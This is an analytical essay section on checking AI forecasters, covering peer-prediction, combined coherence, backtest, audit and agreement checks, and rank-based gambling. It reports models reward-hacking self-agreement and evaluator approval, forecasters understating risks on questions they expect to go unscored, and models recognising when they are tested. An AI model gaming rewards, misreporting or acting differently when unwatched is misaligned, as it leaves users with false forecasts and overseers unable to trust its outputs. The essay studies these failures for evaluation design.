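Copies of one model would defeat most of these schemes without trying to. Suppose three copies of a model all say "yes" to the same randomly chosen 10% of the government's policies. Each copy then says "yes" 10% of the time, as do any two together and all three together. Liu and Chen's equations then give a = 1 and e₀ = 0, so the copies look infallible, and a fourth copy that gives the same answers gets a nearly perfect score. People have to communicate to collude like this, so an organiser can prevent it by keeping them apart, but copies give the same answers even when kept apart.

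Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and the measured error correlations suggest that many are shared. If the true chance of an event is 20% and every other model forecasts 30%, a model that also forecasts 30% matches the median. A model that has corrected the shared bias and forecasts 20% gets a worse peer score. A human forecaster might accept that loss out of pride in being right. Training only on the peer score doesn't reward a model for accepting it, so unless earlier training taught the model to favor accuracy, it corresponds to α = 0 in Karger and colleagues' model.

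The complexity of these schemes matters less for language models than for people, who can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. A model doesn't need to understand the incentive, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned the reward. This makes the Bayesian truth serum easier to use on a model than on a survey panel, but it also makes it easier for training to reach an uninformative equilibrium that earns more reward than honesty.

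Developers can sometimes avoid depending on peers. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. To learn which of ten studies would replicate, an organiser could repeat one picked at random and score only the forecast for that study. A developer could likewise mix questions that will soon resolve with questions that won't, and score a model on the ones that resolve, as long as the model can't tell which are which. A model could easily tell that a question about what would have happened if the US government had rescued Lehman Brothers will never resolve.

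## Combining the checks, and forecasters trained to pass them

A forecaster may give coherent answers, have a clean backtest, pass an audit and agree with other forecasters. How much this should raise a user's confidence depends on how often reliable and unreliable forecasters pass all four checks. Nobody has measured those rates, so the table uses invented ones.

| Check | Reliable forecasters that pass | Unreliable forecasters that pass | Likelihood ratio |
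|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Backtest | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Audit | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

If the user starts at even odds and can multiply the ratios, the odds become 1.5 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 8.1 to 1, a probability of 89%.

Multiplying is valid if the results are independent given reliability, meaning that among reliable forecasters, and separately among unreliable ones, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing another. Differences in general ability could easily break this condition. If forecasters pass a check whenever their ability score reaches its pass mark, and the backtest has the highest pass mark, every forecaster that passes the backtest also passes the other three checks. Then 60% of reliable forecasters and 20% of unreliable ones pass all four, and the probability that a forecaster that passes them all is reliable is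 75%, the same as for the backtest alone. If ability decides all the results for half of each group, and the other half's results are independent, the probability is about 80%.

The probability can even fall below 75%. Suppose the results are independent among reliable forecasters, but unreliable ones that pass the backtest also pass every other check for the same reason, such as copying market prices. Then 44% of reliable forecasters and 20% of unreliable ones pass all four checks, and the probability is only 69%. The three extra passes are weak evidence against the forecaster, because reliable forecasters that pass the backtest sometimes fail another check, while the copiers never do.

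In general, the second ratio has to come from forecasters that have already passed the first check:

P(A and B | reliable) / P(A and B | unreliable) = [P(A | reliable) / P(A | unreliable)] × [P(B | A, reliable) / P(B | A, unreliable)].

There is some evidence that a model's general ability affects its results on several checks. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites strong correlations between models' Brier scores on ForecastBench and both their general chatbot ratings and their estimated training compute. Andrews cites work in which later generations of models broke fewer rules of rational choice. Coherence and a good backtest may therefore both indicate that a model is recent and capable, which the user often already knows.

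### Which checks miss the same faults

A backtest and an agreement check can both miss copying of market prices. A model that finds these prices in its training text or search results will score well on past questions and agree with other models that found the same prices. It will probably pass a coherence check too, since market prices are mostly consistent with each other. An audit of the pages the model read is the check most likely to expose the copying.

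Coherence and agreement checks are also likely to miss the same errors. If several models have learned the same mistaken theory of how recessions start, each model's answers can be consistent with one another and with the other models' answers.

A backtest and an audit are a better pair, because each can catch faults that the other misses. Leaked outcomes improve a backtest score, but an auditor may find them in the saved pages. An epidemic model that wrongly assumes constant growth can pass a reproduction test but forecast past winters poorly. Leakage should also have little effect on coherence, because remembering what happened in 2024 doesn't help a model give consistent answers about 2028.

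### How selection and training weaken a pass

Even with independent checks, the 89% assumes that the developer didn't choose the forecaster because it passed. With the rates in the table, an unreliable forecaster passes all four checks 5.4% of the time. If a developer builds 50 unreliable versions whose results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one passes all four. A developer with 50 reliable versions is almost certain to have one that passes. If the user learns only that some version passed, the likelihood ratio is about 1.07 instead of 8.1.

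Training can make a pass weaker evidence of reliability in a similar way, but it can also improve the forecaster. Suppose 90 of 100 reliable forecasters and 60 of 100 unreliable ones pass a coherence check, so that 60% of those that pass are reliable. Developers then train the 50 that failed until they pass too. If the training teaches them only to pass, all 200 pass and half of them are reliable. If it also makes 20 of the unreliable ones reliable, the share returns to 60%. That gain comes entirely from the 20 that improved, because a check that every forecaster passes can't distinguish between them.

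One way to train a model on agreement is to ask it the same reasoning problem many times and reward the answers that match its most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this improved accuracy at first. With longer training, the reward jumped while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A small model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" to a question about a spinning wheel, and received the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems levelled off after agreement reached its maximum.

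Developers can reduce the problem, for example by ignoring majority answers that look uncertain. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Training for coherence

Lee and colleagues propose a reward based on related questions. For example, a model forecasting a presidential election might also have to forecast whether a candidate will lead the October polls. Lee and colleagues argue that a model with real understanding should do well on several related questions. They worry that a model trained on outcomes can get a higher reward by moving its forecasts towards 0% or 100% without good reasons. Xu and colleagues add that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. Lee and colleagues don't test whether their proposed reward improves accuracy.

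Their proposal goes beyond checking coherence, because many of the related questions would have outcomes of their own. Language models could judge these outcomes, but any mistakes would affect the reward. Paleka and colleagues show that even random mistakes can give a forecaster an incentive to misreport. In their simplified model, if 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster with the true probability for every question gets a slightly better logarithmic score by never reporting a probability below 9% or above 91%.

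Andrews proposes a penalty for incoherence alone. It is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee with a limited total stake:

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, bᵢ is the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys on it (negative if the bettor sells), and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in scenario ω and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster gives 60% to a recession and 60% to no recession, the bettor sells half a ticket on each for 60 cents in total and pays out 50 cents either way, so the penalty is 0.10. Andrews accepts that coherence is not enough and recommends the penalty only alongside other training signals. He reports no experiments with it.

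The best evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found that penalising a forecaster for incoherence made no measurable difference to its accuracy. But without the penalty, sums that should equal 100% had about 3.5 times as much squared error. A coherence check would therefore strongly favour the penalised forecaster over an equally accurate one.

Coherence training may still help users who ask a question in its negative form. The full method improved the Brier score on negated questions from 0.176 to 0.141, close to its score of 0.138 on the original questions. Yuan and colleagues report this result only for the version with the penalty, so the improvement may not come from the penalty.

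Training for accuracy may be a better way to get both accuracy and coherence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models on real outcomes and found better Brier scores and calibration on 965 separate questions. Andrews cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which training on outcomes also made a model more coherent, although the reward did not include coherence.

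### Gambling for first place

Outcome-based scores can also reward the wrong forecaster if users or developers pick whoever scores best. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and 100 questions ask about events that each have a two-thirds chance of happening if one party wins and a one-third chance if the other does. The events are independent given the winner.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score, but a prize based on rank can still reward gambling. For example, an honest forecaster gives every event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes that the first party will win and gives every event 67%. Its expected score is 0.222 if that party wins and 0.333 if it loses, which averages to 0.278, worse than the honest score. But when that party wins, the gambler beats the honest forecaster about 96% of the time, so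 it comes first in nearly half of all such contests.

Paleka and colleagues give a similar example using coin flips and the logarithmic score. When they add a second gambler who bets on the other side, the honest forecaster almost never wins. They also cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They don't know whether AI forecasters do this, but a leaderboard can have the same problem even if none do. If many models have different biases, the top model may be there because its bias happened to match events.

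The gambler would also pass a coherence check, because all its answers describe a world in which the same party has won.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different starting dates as well as different resolution dates, so that one election doesn't affect every test. With three such periods, each dominated by a different 50-50 election, the gambler has a better expected average than the honest forecaster only if it picks all three winners, which happens one time in eight. But if eight gamblers cover all eight combinations, one of them will always pick all three winners.

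### When a forecaster knows what will be scored

Scoring a random sample of questions can reward honest answers to all of them, but only if the organiser picks the sample after collecting the forecasts, every question has some chance of being picked, and nothing else rewards a different answer.

Other rewards make rare scoring a problem. Suppose training also rewards user approval, and users like reassuring forecasts. Let the approval reward be 0.02d for understating a risk by d, where 10 percentage points is d = 0.1. If the organiser scores a share s of the questions, understating the risk worsens the expected Brier score by sd². The forecaster does best with

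d = 0.02/(2s) = 0.01/s.

The forecaster understates risks by 1 percentage point if the organiser scores every question, and by 10 points if the organiser scores one in ten. Multiplying each score by ten would reduce the 10-point error to 1 point, but no multiplier helps if the forecaster knows that a question has no chance of being scored.

Mixing questions that will resolve with questions that won't has the same limit. It can work for conditional questions about policies that a government may or may not adopt, because the forecaster doesn't know which conditions will be met. It's much less useful for a question about 2100, since the forecaster can tell from the date that nobody will score it soon. Even if the forecaster answers that question honestly, its forecast may be poor, because no outcome has ever corrected its long-range mistakes.

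*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an encouraging result from a related experiment, in which a model earned rewards when an evaluator judged its solutions correct. After long training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get wrong solutions approved. Giving the evaluator true answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. But these were reasoning problems, and those with and without supplied answers were presumably similar, so the result may not carry over to forecasts for 2028 and 2100.

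Models can often recognise tests of other kinds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites examples from open and proprietary models, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests, but also that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It is therefore risky to assume that AI forecasters can't tell which questions will go unscored, though this evidence doesn't show that they answer those questions less honestly.

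### Whether the checks remain useful

The best argument for keeping partial checks when forecasters are trained to pass them is that failures can become more informative as passes become less so. If 90% of reliable forecasters and 60% of unreliable ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a forecaster is reliable by 1.5, and a failure divides them by 4. If training raises the pass rates to 99% and 85%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.16, but a failure divides them by 15. Failures will be rarer, but a contradiction between answers still proves that at least one is wrong.

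An imperfect check can also be a useful training signal if its errors point in different directions, because they should then largely cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace verified answers, focusing on whether the errors in the reward share a component across a batch of questions. Developers can also keep some checks out of training or, as Andrews suggests, have a second model keep inventing new coherence problems.

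The main argument against relying on these checks is that forecasters often share the same errors. If most models overestimate how quickly technologies will arrive, rewarding agreement will reinforce the bias, and asking more questions won't cancel it out. An uninformative forecaster can also pass several checks at once. If it treats every scenario as equally likely, its forecasts are perfectly coherent, they agree with those of any other forecaster that learned to do the same, and its code can do exactly what its description says. A backtest on short-range questions would probably reveal the problem, but no backtest is possible for questions about 2100 because none have resolved.
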